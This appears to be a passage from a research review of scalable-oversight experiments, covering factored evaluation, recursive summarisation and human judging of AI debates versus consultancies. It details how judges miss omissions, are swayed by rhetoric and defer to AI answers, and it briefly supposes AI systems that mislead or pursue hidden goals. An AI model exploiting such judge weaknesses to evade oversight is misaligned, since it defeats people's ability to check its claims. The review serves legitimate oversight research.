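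In 8 of the 9 false acceptances, the judges failed to notice that key evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer stressed the film's politics, stressed its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. None of them said that the politics was what the reviewer wanted people to see, though together they seemed to support the claim. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't point out the gap by quoting the review, because the review doesn't discuss the argument.

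People seem to find omissions hard to detect in general. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning written by AI models and found that people had more trouble detecting omissions than contradictions or invented facts, which are visible in the text.

Another of Ought's claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and said the film was about "slumming brats". A judge who saw only these quotations might well think the activists were teenagers. But the reviewer meant immature adults, and mentioned elsewhere, for instance, that one of them had graduated from college.

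Ought describes a claim of this sort as more than 60% likely to be true given the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the full text. To move a claim from 60% to 10%, the rest of the review has to provide evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 13.5. Suppose this evidence consists of four independent clues scattered through the review, each of which halves the odds. Together they lower the probability to about 9%. But if the opposing expert has room to quote only one of them, the probability falls only to 43%, and the claim looks like an open question. Ought's judges saw at most 200 characters of rebuttal, while a review might run to 5,000.

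Both arguments left something out, but the judges made different mistakes in the two cases. A judge who thought the activists were probably teenagers had judged the quotations correctly, but one who approved the claim about the banned film had failed to notice an unsupported step between two sentences on the same screen.

Scattered evidence also caused problems for true claims. In 6 of the 12 wrongly rejected arguments, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect, as in the paragraph about Ruth. Similarly, a critic might spend two paragraphs describing the scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word. The experts contributed to the error in 8 of the 12 cases, for example by choosing a claim whose truth was unclear or by making a subclaim too specific.

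### Would larger trees help?

Ought hoped that arguments five levels deep would eventually let people judge claims about whole collections of books.

A larger tree might well help with the activists example. If the opposing expert could write "these characters are adults" as a claim and support it with four quotations of its own, someone could judge that claim separately and weigh the quotations together. A larger tree could also break up steps that were too complicated, which Ought cited as a cause of 8 of the 9 false acceptances, though an argument could fail for more than one reason.

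Letting an opponent write sentences would help a judge catch the leap in the argument about the banned film more than changing the size of the pieces would. The opponent could point out that the reviewer never praised the politics, and the judge would only have to check that objection instead of noticing the missing praise unaided. Splitting the argument more finely without such an opponent might make the leap harder to catch. "The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading" is true, so a judge who saw only that sentence would be right to approve it.

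I'd expect — or rather, one should expect — tone to be the hardest case.

A tree could describe each of Ruth's bad encounters in its own subclaim, but someone would still have to read them together to feel that the reviewer is on her side, and that person would be reading something close to the original paragraph.

Larger trees also give sceptics more opportunities to reject a sound argument. Ought's best setting accepted 42% of true claims, with about four steps per argument. With four times as many steps, it would accept only about 3% of true claims, assuming each step was as likely to pass as before and independent of the others. Avoiding this would require much more consistent judges or dropping the weakest-link rule.

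Ought never ran the larger trees. According to *automating reasoning about the future at ought*, Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, a software tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### Programming in relay

An earlier experiment divided the work among people as well as the checking. In Goldhaber and Evans's *solving math problems by relay*, 103 programmers took turns on mathematical programming puzzles between September and November 2018. Each had ten minutes to read the problem, the notes and the code so far, and add to them before a new player took over. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

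The players started 40 problems and solved four. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole ten minutes to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a job that didn't require understanding the full problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The longest chain, with 41 players, probably failed because of one faulty line of code. Nobody found it because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand both the problem and the program well enough.

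These numbers are weaker evidence against splitting up the work than they seem. The players spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, which is about what a single programmer might have needed. Many problems got much less time, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Goldhaber and Evans didn't carefully compare the players with people working alone, and they thought experienced players might do better. Every player also saw the original problem, so the experiment tested handing work over more than judging isolated parts. The faulty line is still instructive, because finding it required knowing what the rest of the program was for.

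### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to much longer texts. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that could take in only 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) at once, to summarise novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Human labelers trained it by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two, and they judged each summary only against the passage or summaries it was based on. They didn't have to read the book, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

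For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. This was impressive at the time, but the model's summaries scored well below the human ones on average, and many read like lists of events.

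The full summaries also got much lower ratings than any of the separate tasks that produced them, partly because mistakes in lower-level summaries carry over into the summaries built from them. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he wanted to marry her. A labeler one level up, who had only the summaries, would have had no reason to object. An advantage of this method is that a person with the whole tree of summaries can trace such a claim back to the original text.

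Splitting up a text can also lose information without introducing a false statement that someone could trace. Wu and colleagues imagine a novel in which love or resentment builds up through many small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so every summary can be a fair account of its chapter while the main theme of the book disappears. Modern models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split up, but human judges still do because they don't want to read 100,000 words to rate one summary.

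### When one person can see all the parts

The most favourable evidence comes from an experiment that divided the material into parts but had each person work on the whole. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to repair faulty programs written by GPT-4. In one condition, an AI model had first divided the program into short functions, each with a description of what it does. The model had learned from earlier repairs which divisions helped people.

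Thirty programmers spent 177 hours on the study, which used 30 test problems. The 19 non-experts repaired 30% of the programs in their original form and 63.3% of the divided ones. The 11 experts, some of whom had won medals in national or international olympiads, repaired 56.7% of the originals and 90% of the divided programs. Dividing the programs also cut the time non-experts needed to reach a given level of quality from 40 minutes to 12. The benefit came mostly on hard problems and almost vanished on easy ones.

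Dividing a program into parts helped people notice omissions. In one case, the model put two special cases into separate, clearly named functions, and people quickly realised that a third was missing. In another, the layout made it obvious that the program treated a set of doors as independent, though the problem linked them. People could spot these faults because they could see the entire program. Ought's judges might have done better if they, too, had been able to see the whole claim tree.

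Another difference is that a programmer can test a repaired program by running it on examples, which isn't possible with a film review. The AI model was also trying to help, whereas an adversarial debater could divide an argument to hide its weak point.

People are also bad at predicting which divisions will help them. Wen and colleagues showed participants two ways of dividing a program and asked which would be more useful. The participants chose correctly 49.5% of the time, which is about chance, while GPT-3.5 was correct 62.5% of the time when given records of earlier repairs. If this holds for arguments too, developers will have to measure which divisions help judges instead of relying on the judges' preferences.

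In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), people checking reasoning laid out in parts identified a planted error 95.5% of the time and wrongly flagged correct reasoning 7.7% of the time. But they didn't consistently agree on which steps mattered or how the steps supported each other, and an aggregation rule requires both. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people verified AI reasoning more accurately and quickly in interactive formats than in ordinary text.

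*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tried to shrink the judge's task differently, by having people assess a critique of an answer, or a critique of that critique, instead of the answer itself. This made their evaluations more effective for similar effort. Unlike Ought's experiments, none of these studies gives separate steps of an argument to people who cannot see the rest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) still describes empirical testing of scalable oversight as limited.

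### The case against splitting

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that these difficulties were predictable. Wentworth called the tree of helpers, each working for a few minutes, an infinite bureaucracy, and asked why anyone would expect it to work when ordinary bureaucracies, staffed mostly by decent people trying to help, work so badly. Wentworth acknowledged that the tone was deliberately one-sided.

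Wentworth's underlying argument is that explaining a problem to someone else takes a lot of effort. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contract law to write a better contract than the two together. Companies have had strong incentives to solve this problem for centuries, and they haven't. Wentworth accepts that some work divides well, as on a production line, and is more hopeful about mathematics. But a general method for supervising AI has to divide nearly everything, and it may fail if there is even one part that people can't divide.

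Wei Dai replied that economists mostly attribute organisations' inefficiencies to people's conflicting interests, which copies of a single AI system might not have. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about twenty people with a common goal still have plenty of trouble coordinating. Another participant described a shared house during the pandemic, where the housemates trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They saved most of that time by charging one another a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection. They had struggled because they lacked an easy way to tell each other what a risk was worth, not because their goals conflicted.

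Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that developers could train one AI model in an elaborate way of working and then copy it, while a company has to train every employee. Wentworth found this persuasive, but thought that if the whole approach depended on it, researchers should already be testing such ways of working on people. Shah had also predicted before the relay began that ten minutes would be far too short for one of its harder problems. Both optimists and sceptics had therefore expected the result, so it did little to show which side was right.

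Much of Wentworth's case concerns producing work, and judging work may be easier. A finished Sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. Ought had switched from dividing tasks to dividing evaluation in 2019 partly for this reason. This is a better reply to the complaint about the relay than to the one about the contract, because a clerk can confirm that every clause is legally valid without knowing what the owner wanted the contract to do.

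## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Unlike Ought's experiments, most experiments on debate give one judge the whole exchange and measure how often the judge picks the right side. This accuracy matters most in practice, but judges can reach the same verdict in several ways. Suppose a judge rules for Bali in the holiday debate. She may have noticed that the answer depended on the expedited passport service and checked how long it takes. She may have found the case for Bali more coherent overall, already known that the passport would arrive, or trusted whichever system sounded more knowledgeable about travel. If she is right 70% of the time, that figure alone doesn't show which method she uses, and the mathematical guarantees hold only for a judge who checks.

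### Stories the judge couldn't read

The early experiments used QuALITY, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly stories. Parrish and colleagues published two studies in 2022, one with a single round of arguments and the other with two. People who hadn't read the whole text saw arguments for the right answer and for a wrong one. The arguments didn't make them more accurate in either study, but in the first, people did better when they were given short extracts chosen by someone who knew the text.

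In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) hid the text from the judge. According to *Arguing for the truth*, a later study of AI debate, people wrote the debates, and the judge had to rely on their arguments and the excerpts they chose to reveal. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Consultancy was a fairly strong alternative because judges could question the consultant for as long as they liked, though they received a penalty for each turn.

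In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models. Human judges who couldn't read the text were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the possible answers. Judges also did better with debate than with consultancy, no matter how many of their less confident verdicts the researchers excluded.

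Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants became more persuasive. If judges had simply rewarded eloquence, equal improvements on both sides of a debate should have cancelled out. Greater skill evidently helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more, probably because debaters could quote the text.

### What a verified quotation settles

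In both experiments with a hidden text, the judge could rely on quotations being genuine. Khan and colleagues had a program check each quotation against the text and mark those that matched.

This gives the judge a local check that takes no effort and almost never fails. Suppose the question is why a captain turned her ship back. One debater says a storm was coming and quotes "the barometer had dropped all morning". The other says the crew had mutinied and quotes "not one man would touch the ropes". The judge knows both sentences are in the story. If there was no mutiny, the dishonest debater can't invent a scene in which the sailors seize the wheel, and the honest debater may be able to quote a later passage in which the crew sing at their work.

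The program doesn't determine what the quoted sentences mean. Nobody would touch the ropes, for example, but perhaps that was because they were covered in ice. The judge still has to decide which quotation is relevant to the question and what the rest of the story might contain, as Ought's judges did with the "slumming brats". Neither experiment required the debaters to narrow their dispute to one claim for the judge to decide, so a judge could have reached a correct verdict from one decisive quotation or from an overall sense of which answer fitted the extracts better.

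Most questions can't be settled by quoting a text. A story is the final authority on its own plot, but a medical paper may be wrong, so a verified quote from it proves little about medicine. And no one has written down whether a new AI system secretly pursues its own goals. The closest practical equivalent to the story is probably a reliable log of what an AI agent did. A debater could quote the log to prove that the agent deleted a file, but not to prove why.

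Hiding the text also means the judge starts out knowing almost nothing, so nearly any genuine extract is useful. The high accuracy in these experiments may come as much from the information debaters supplied as from the judges' ability to weigh opposing arguments.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judges who already had strong views about COVID-19. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream beliefs and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. In a debate, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In a consultancy, one copy argued for an answer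 the researchers had assigned at random.

Judges could have used their questions to narrow the dispute to something checkable, but they didn't have to, and they couldn't open the sources. The debaters cited web pages from a pool in which the researchers had deliberately included misinformation, so even a genuine citation showed only that someone had published the claim.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that mainstream judges benefited most. These judges were 15.2 percentage points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, while the difference among sceptics was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. But debate helped both groups about equally, raising accuracy by 6.9 points among mainstream judges and 7.0 among sceptics. Consultancy lowered mainstream judges'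 accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%.

A lone consultant, GPT-4o, did the most damage when the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges kept the right answer in only 49% of these sessions. When the judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched to the right answer in 75% of sessions, so judges could evidently tell good advice from bad to some extent.

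The judges' confidence followed a similar pattern. The Brier score is one measure of how well confidence matches the truth. It is the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the outcome, so lower is better. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than their score after consultancies.

The comparison between debate and consultancy isn't quite fair. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Because these judges were selected this way and had already practised, they might also have resisted a consultant better than the original group did. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% doesn't depend on this comparison.

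The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Across the COVID-19 and climate claims, debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points. The overall gap for COVID-19 was about 10 points, so debate's advantage on climate was probably smaller.

Rahman and colleagues also asked judges to explain their final verdicts in writing. One debate concerned the claim that most patients who recover from COVID-19 make antibodies. The debater who disputed this argued mainly that antibodies fade and may not protect against reinfection. The debater who defended it correctly pointed out that the claim was about making antibodies, not keeping them, and that 94% of patients in one study had raised levels. That would have been enough to settle the debate, but the judge twice asked whether antibodies could last for decades. The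 judge then sided with the defender because the arguments were "quite convincing" and it "makes sense" that recovering patients would build immunity. The explanation mentions neither the 94% nor the irrelevance of fading antibodies. It reads like a holistic judgment, supported by what the judge already found plausible. A single explanation can't establish what judges generally do, and this judge may have noticed the decisive point without writing it down.

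### Plausible falsehoods about technology

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues picked subjects on which most people have only weak opinions, such as exascale computing and 3D-printed organs. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built supersonic aircraft or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

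In one debate, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other debater replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't really exist. The dispute depended almost entirely on whether Concorde carried paying passengers, but the format didn't direct the judge to that point. Participants were also told not to look anything up, so they had to remember Concorde or decide which debater to believe.

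Participants in the experiments in the table below answered the same question before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant, except in the third row, where the second question was a different one on the same general topic. In the last two rows, participants later discussed the debate with others, but the figures are for the answers they gave before that discussion.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before and after |
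|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57, 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58, 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53, 57 |
| Debate before a discussion among people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 56, 66 |
| Debate before a discussion with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 63, 71 |

The study had 507 participants, but its main result comes from the 92 in the second row. Before the debate 38 of them were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6%) were. The debate corrected 19 people and misled 4, which is encouraging. But the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so we can't conclude from this group alone that people who read a debate do better than a coin toss. The group's accuracy before the debate was also unusually low.

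The last two rows add evidence, because those participants also read a debate and answered the same question again before talking to anyone. Among all 324 people who did this, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with a margin of error of about 5 points on the second figure. This gain is smaller than the 16 points in the main result, but it comes from many more people, and their accuracy after reading the debate was above chance.

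Consultancy raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate. Debate also raised confidence, but the more confident verdicts were somewhat more likely to be correct. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. A developer could discard doubtful verdicts this way, but would lose most of the data.

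Combining several people's verdicts also helped. Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the two rules differed by only two groups out of 72, so it is too early to conclude that weighting by confidence helps. The benefit of voting also doesn't imply anything special about debate, because three people who are each right 59% of the time, and who err independently, will have a correct majority about 63% of the time.

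Discussion helped the judges less than voting did. Among people who discussed the debate with one another for three to ten minutes, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.2%, while confidence rose from 66 to 71. All these votes were conclusion-based, since nobody voted separately on premises such as whether Concorde had flown.

### One claim or the whole picture

The third row of the table comes closest to testing which beliefs people revise when they change their minds. After the debate about American policy, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Participants would have reason to do better on this question if they had revised their whole picture of supersonic travel, but not if they had revised only the claim about the 1970s ban.

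Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the related one, which is almost the same as when people answered the question that had been debated. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, but the evidence is weak. The increase was not statistically significant, and the true difference between the two conditions could plausibly be anything from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. The second question may also have been easier, which could explain part of the increase.

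Even a clear improvement on a related question would be hard to interpret, because a person could do well either by judging holistically or by checking a single claim and reasoning sensibly from it. Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a general position throughout, so a debate about the 1970s also contained arguments about whether supersonic aircraft worked at all. A judge who learned from that debate that Concorde had carried passengers since 1976 could infer that the aircraft in the accident was probably a commercial one, without changing their broader view of aviation.

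The results for people with different starting views are slight evidence of a broader change. Among people who initially believed the false general statement, accuracy rose from 31% on the first question to 48% on the related one. Among those who initially believed the true statement, it went from 73% to 71%. If debates correct people's general views, those who started with the wrong view should gain most, and they did. But they also had much more room to improve, and 48% is still no better than guessing.

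People's beliefs weren't very coherent before the debate either. Their specific answers matched their general view only 67% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Asking for the general view again after the debate, along with several related questions, would have helped show how much people had revised. Someone who had revised their whole picture should change most of these answers together, rather than only the answers that follow from a single revised claim.

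### AI judges reading the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the same kind of debates, with mixed results. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debates and 78.9% after them, a decline just short of statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the answers from their training, so the debates had less room to raise their accuracy than to raise people's, and more room to lower it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

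The researchers created judges with mistaken beliefs by telling some models to adopt the false general view. Debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44% among people who began with that view, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it was told to hold it. The model improved slightly when told to hold the true view. This pattern was stronger in the condition with a related question, where the model's accuracy rose from 89% to 96% with the true view and fell from 15% to 6% with the false one. The model appears to have used the debate to support whichever position it already had.

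That resembles the coherence shifts that Holyoak and Simon found in students, but the instructions could explain it more simply. They told the model to answer authentically from an assigned perspective and also to revise that perspective if the debate gave sufficiently strong reasons. A model that gave more weight to the first instruction would tend to keep its assigned view even if it judged every argument correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, under similar instructions to hold the false view, improved from 4% to 20%.

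The effect of discussion among AI judges also depended on who was on the panel. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up their view 16.5% of the time when it was correct and 8.6% of the time when it was incorrect. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed: they gave up correct views 11.1% of the time and incorrect ones 27.8% of the time. This supports Voudouris's argument that juries need members who make different errors, though the judges on the mixed panels also had different fictional personalities, and either difference could be responsible.

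Rahman and colleagues got a more favourable result with AI judges. After debates on COVID-19, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, about as often as people. Its accuracy was 78.5% when it imitated participants with particular demographic traits and beliefs and the debaters knew those traits and beliefs.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

A judge may also reach a verdict by trusting the AI system instead of evaluating the arguments. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who chatted with an AI model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, and credited techniques such as cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that trust in the model explains part of this influential result.

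Recchia and colleagues found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for people who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This suggests that people used a much simpler strategy, answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. Hard questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring. But the pattern disappeared on questions about long stories, where people couldn't have known the answers because they had no time to read the stories.

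Some arithmetic shows why the strategy looks better than it is. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a score of 65%. A model is right 70% of the time on any of them. If the person answers the 30% and accepts the model's answer to everything else, their joint score is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79%.

The team scores higher than either member alone, though nobody has evaluated an argument. Now suppose the model is right 99% of the time and the person is right 97% of the time when they feel certain. The joint score is 98.4%, slightly below the model's own. The person now adds errors and still catches none of the model's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves, which are the ones that need oversight.

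In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people would be able to answer, about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-choice questions and could chat freely with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. Half of them also read a one-turn debate, with one AI-written argument for each answer. GPT-3.5 alone scored 75%. People who only chatted with it scored 69%, which was significantly worse, and people who also read the debates scored 73%.

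A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), helps explain why people did worse than the model they were consulting. Each person was given four questions, three that the model had already answered correctly and one that it had got wrong. People gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model had been wrong. Since they were right about 71% of the time overall, they must also have given a wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576 cases where the model had been right, which is more than the 72 errors they corrected.

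Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and the participants' notes on their reasoning. In 20, the model gave the correct answer this time. In 40, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had put together information from several questions, or both. The other 12 included four people who apparently clicked the opposite of what they meant and six who had learned nothing useful. More than half of the successes therefore involved real scrutiny, which nobody could have learned from the accuracy figures. Catching a contradiction is a kind of local check, since the judge only has to compare two statements.

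Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it also made them trust the model less in general. Chatting with the model multiplied the odds that people gave its original answer by about 5 if they hadn't read the arguments, and by about 2.9 if they had. Greater distrust alone would make people more accurate when the model is wrong and less accurate when it is right. The experiment found no clear evidence that the arguments made people better at telling whether the model was right. On a measure that also took account of people's confidence, those who had read both arguments did slightly worse.

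### Research that made people surer

The main study by Recchia and colleagues gave people far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers, though it wasn't a debate. They recruited 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions from the same four fields over several weeks. For each question, participants saw an answer from GPT-4, with a warning that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half the participants also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, the people with suggestions on 73%, and those without on 74%.

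After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research was of some help. Their written explanations help explain what went wrong. One person found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another couldn't make sense of the legal material and accepted the answer because "more often than not, AI is correct".

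Finding no contradiction is evidence for an answer, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to find one if the answer was wrong. Suppose a person is 75% confident in an answer, and 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer one time in five and never casts doubt on a right one. If the research finds no error, the person's confidence should rise only to 79%. Across all wrong answers, including those the research exposes, average confidence should fall to about 63%. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. They seem to have treated a search that was unlikely to find the error as if it had been thorough.

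The suggested questions didn't solve this. Experts who examined them for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong thought that, on average, only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer. One participant said they had checked whether their findings agreed with the AI on each suggestion, reasoning that a wrong answer would fail somewhere. This is reasonable if somebody has chosen checks that a wrong answer would fail. Otherwise, as with Ms Hale's reference letter, every item can pass because the list omits the one that matters.

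In a debate, an opponent can point to the missing check. A judge also can't simply defer to the AI when two copies of it disagree, but the usual comparison with ordinary consultancy exaggerates this advantage. In ordinary consultancy, researchers assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers is right only 50% of the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing debate with open consultancy, in which the AI chooses its own answer. A judge who always deferred to GPT-4 would then have been right 75% of the time. They knew of no public experiment in which human judges with any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with a frontier model. The usual comparison can be defended on the grounds that a consultant arguing for a wrong answer stands in for an AI system that tries to mislead people, and such a system wouldn't choose the right answer 75% of the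 time.

### How to find out what judges do

Written reasons are the best evidence in these studies of how judges decide, but judges write them after reaching a verdict, so they are open to the same doubt as Pennington and Hastie's interviews. The reasons in Recchia and colleagues' study are more useful than most because participants described what they had searched for and what they had failed to find.

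A better experiment would let each judge have one claim verified before giving a verdict. In the debate about supersonic flight, a judge who understood what the dispute depended on would ask whether Concorde had carried paying passengers. A judge who asked for the exact year of the ban probably hadn't found the decisive point, even if the verdict was correct. The researchers could then see whether the verdicts were consistent with what the judges had learned. If a third of the judges who learned that Concorde had carried paying passengers still ruled for the other side, those judges would be relying on something else.

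The researchers could also choose at random whether to verify the decisive claim or a side issue. Judges who base their verdicts on local checks should respond strongly to the result for the decisive claim and hardly at all to the result for the side issue. Judges who go by which debater seems more trustworthy should respond to both. To detect coherence shifts, the researchers could use Holyoak and Simon's before-and-after ratings to see whether learning about Concorde also changed a judge's opinion of how well a debater had described sonic booms.

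Asking judges to pick a claim might make them reason more carefully, so some judges should read the debate and give only a verdict, as Carro and colleagues' participants did. The experiment would also need about 360 people in each group, roughly four times as many as read the debates behind Carro and colleagues' main result, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 58% to 68%.

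## Experiments that change how a case is presented but not whether it is true

Researchers can also learn what judges respond to by changing how a debate presents the facts but not the facts themselves. To test whether length persuades judges, for example, they can lengthen the true side's argument in some debates and the false side's in others. Observing that longer arguments win more often wouldn't show this, because the side with the truth may have more to say. If length itself persuades judges, each side will win more often when its argument is longer. Judges who respond only to the facts will reach the same verdict whichever argument is longer.

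### Debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) applied this design to four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each side described the facts, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal, without inventing evidence. The judges read only the debate.

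Each story had one plain debate and sixteen altered ones. In each altered debate, one debater did one of four things in its accusation and rebuttal: it kept returning to the facts it had opened with, argued at greater length, relied on a fallacy, or used technical and legal-sounding language. The other side's speeches stayed the same.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for naming the real culprit. On average, the alterations shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between how often people sided with the first speaker when that speaker's case was altered (66.9%) and when the opponent's was (49.7%).

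The separate estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for technical language, 9.2 for returning to the opening facts and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged each kind of debate. There was also no evidence that the four effects differed. The study therefore supports a general effect of presentation but does not identify which feature caused it.

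The 8.6 points also come from rhetoric selected for its effect on AI models, so they are not an average for ordinary rhetoric. Liu and colleagues had six models judge every altered debate, kept only the debates where the alteration moved at least one model towards the altered side and none away from it, and rewrote the rest. Training a debater to win would select its rhetoric in a similar way, probably much more harshly, so the figure may be too low for trained debaters, the case that matters most.

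Two details of the design make the result harder to interpret. First, the changes went slightly beyond style, because the longer arguments contained an extra supporting reason and a fallacy is a fault in the reasoning. Second, the opponent's speeches stayed the same, so the opponent was always answering the plain version of the case and could not point out the fallacy, which debate relies on opponents to do.

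Judges named the real culprit only about 51% of the time, with or without an alteration. Because the features helped the true side as often as the false one, accuracy didn't fall. But judges who could barely tell who was guilty had little besides presentation to go on. Arguing the true side gained a debater only about 1.5 points, measured in the same way as the 8.6 points. Both figures have wide margins of error, and the innocent suspects looked unusually guilty. Still, training a debater on these verdicts would have rewarded better presentation more than arguing for the truth.

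Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They attribute the gap to speaking order, but they never varied the order for a given story. The true side went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and accuracy by story ranged from 29% to 72%. If the true side happened to speak first in the easier stories, the same gap would appear even if order had no effect.

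### Heel marks and large pockets

Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts in English, 43 of the 56 who relied mainly on physical evidence were right (77%), compared with 86 of the other 186 (46%). This seems to favor local checks, since a judge can decide whether a mark in the carpet fits a suspect's shoe largely without considering the rest of the case.

However, nearly all of these 56 judges had read about one of the two easier stories. In one, about a stolen necklace, marks from a heel pointed to the thief, while the innocent colonel had a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, and the others 4 times out of 16. In the other story, about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence were right less often than the rest (63% against 76%). The advantage therefore comes from a single story in which the decisive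 clue happened to be physical. Relying on physical evidence also did not protect judges from the alterations, since those who did so sided with the altered case in 31 of 45 altered debates, slightly more often than judges in general.

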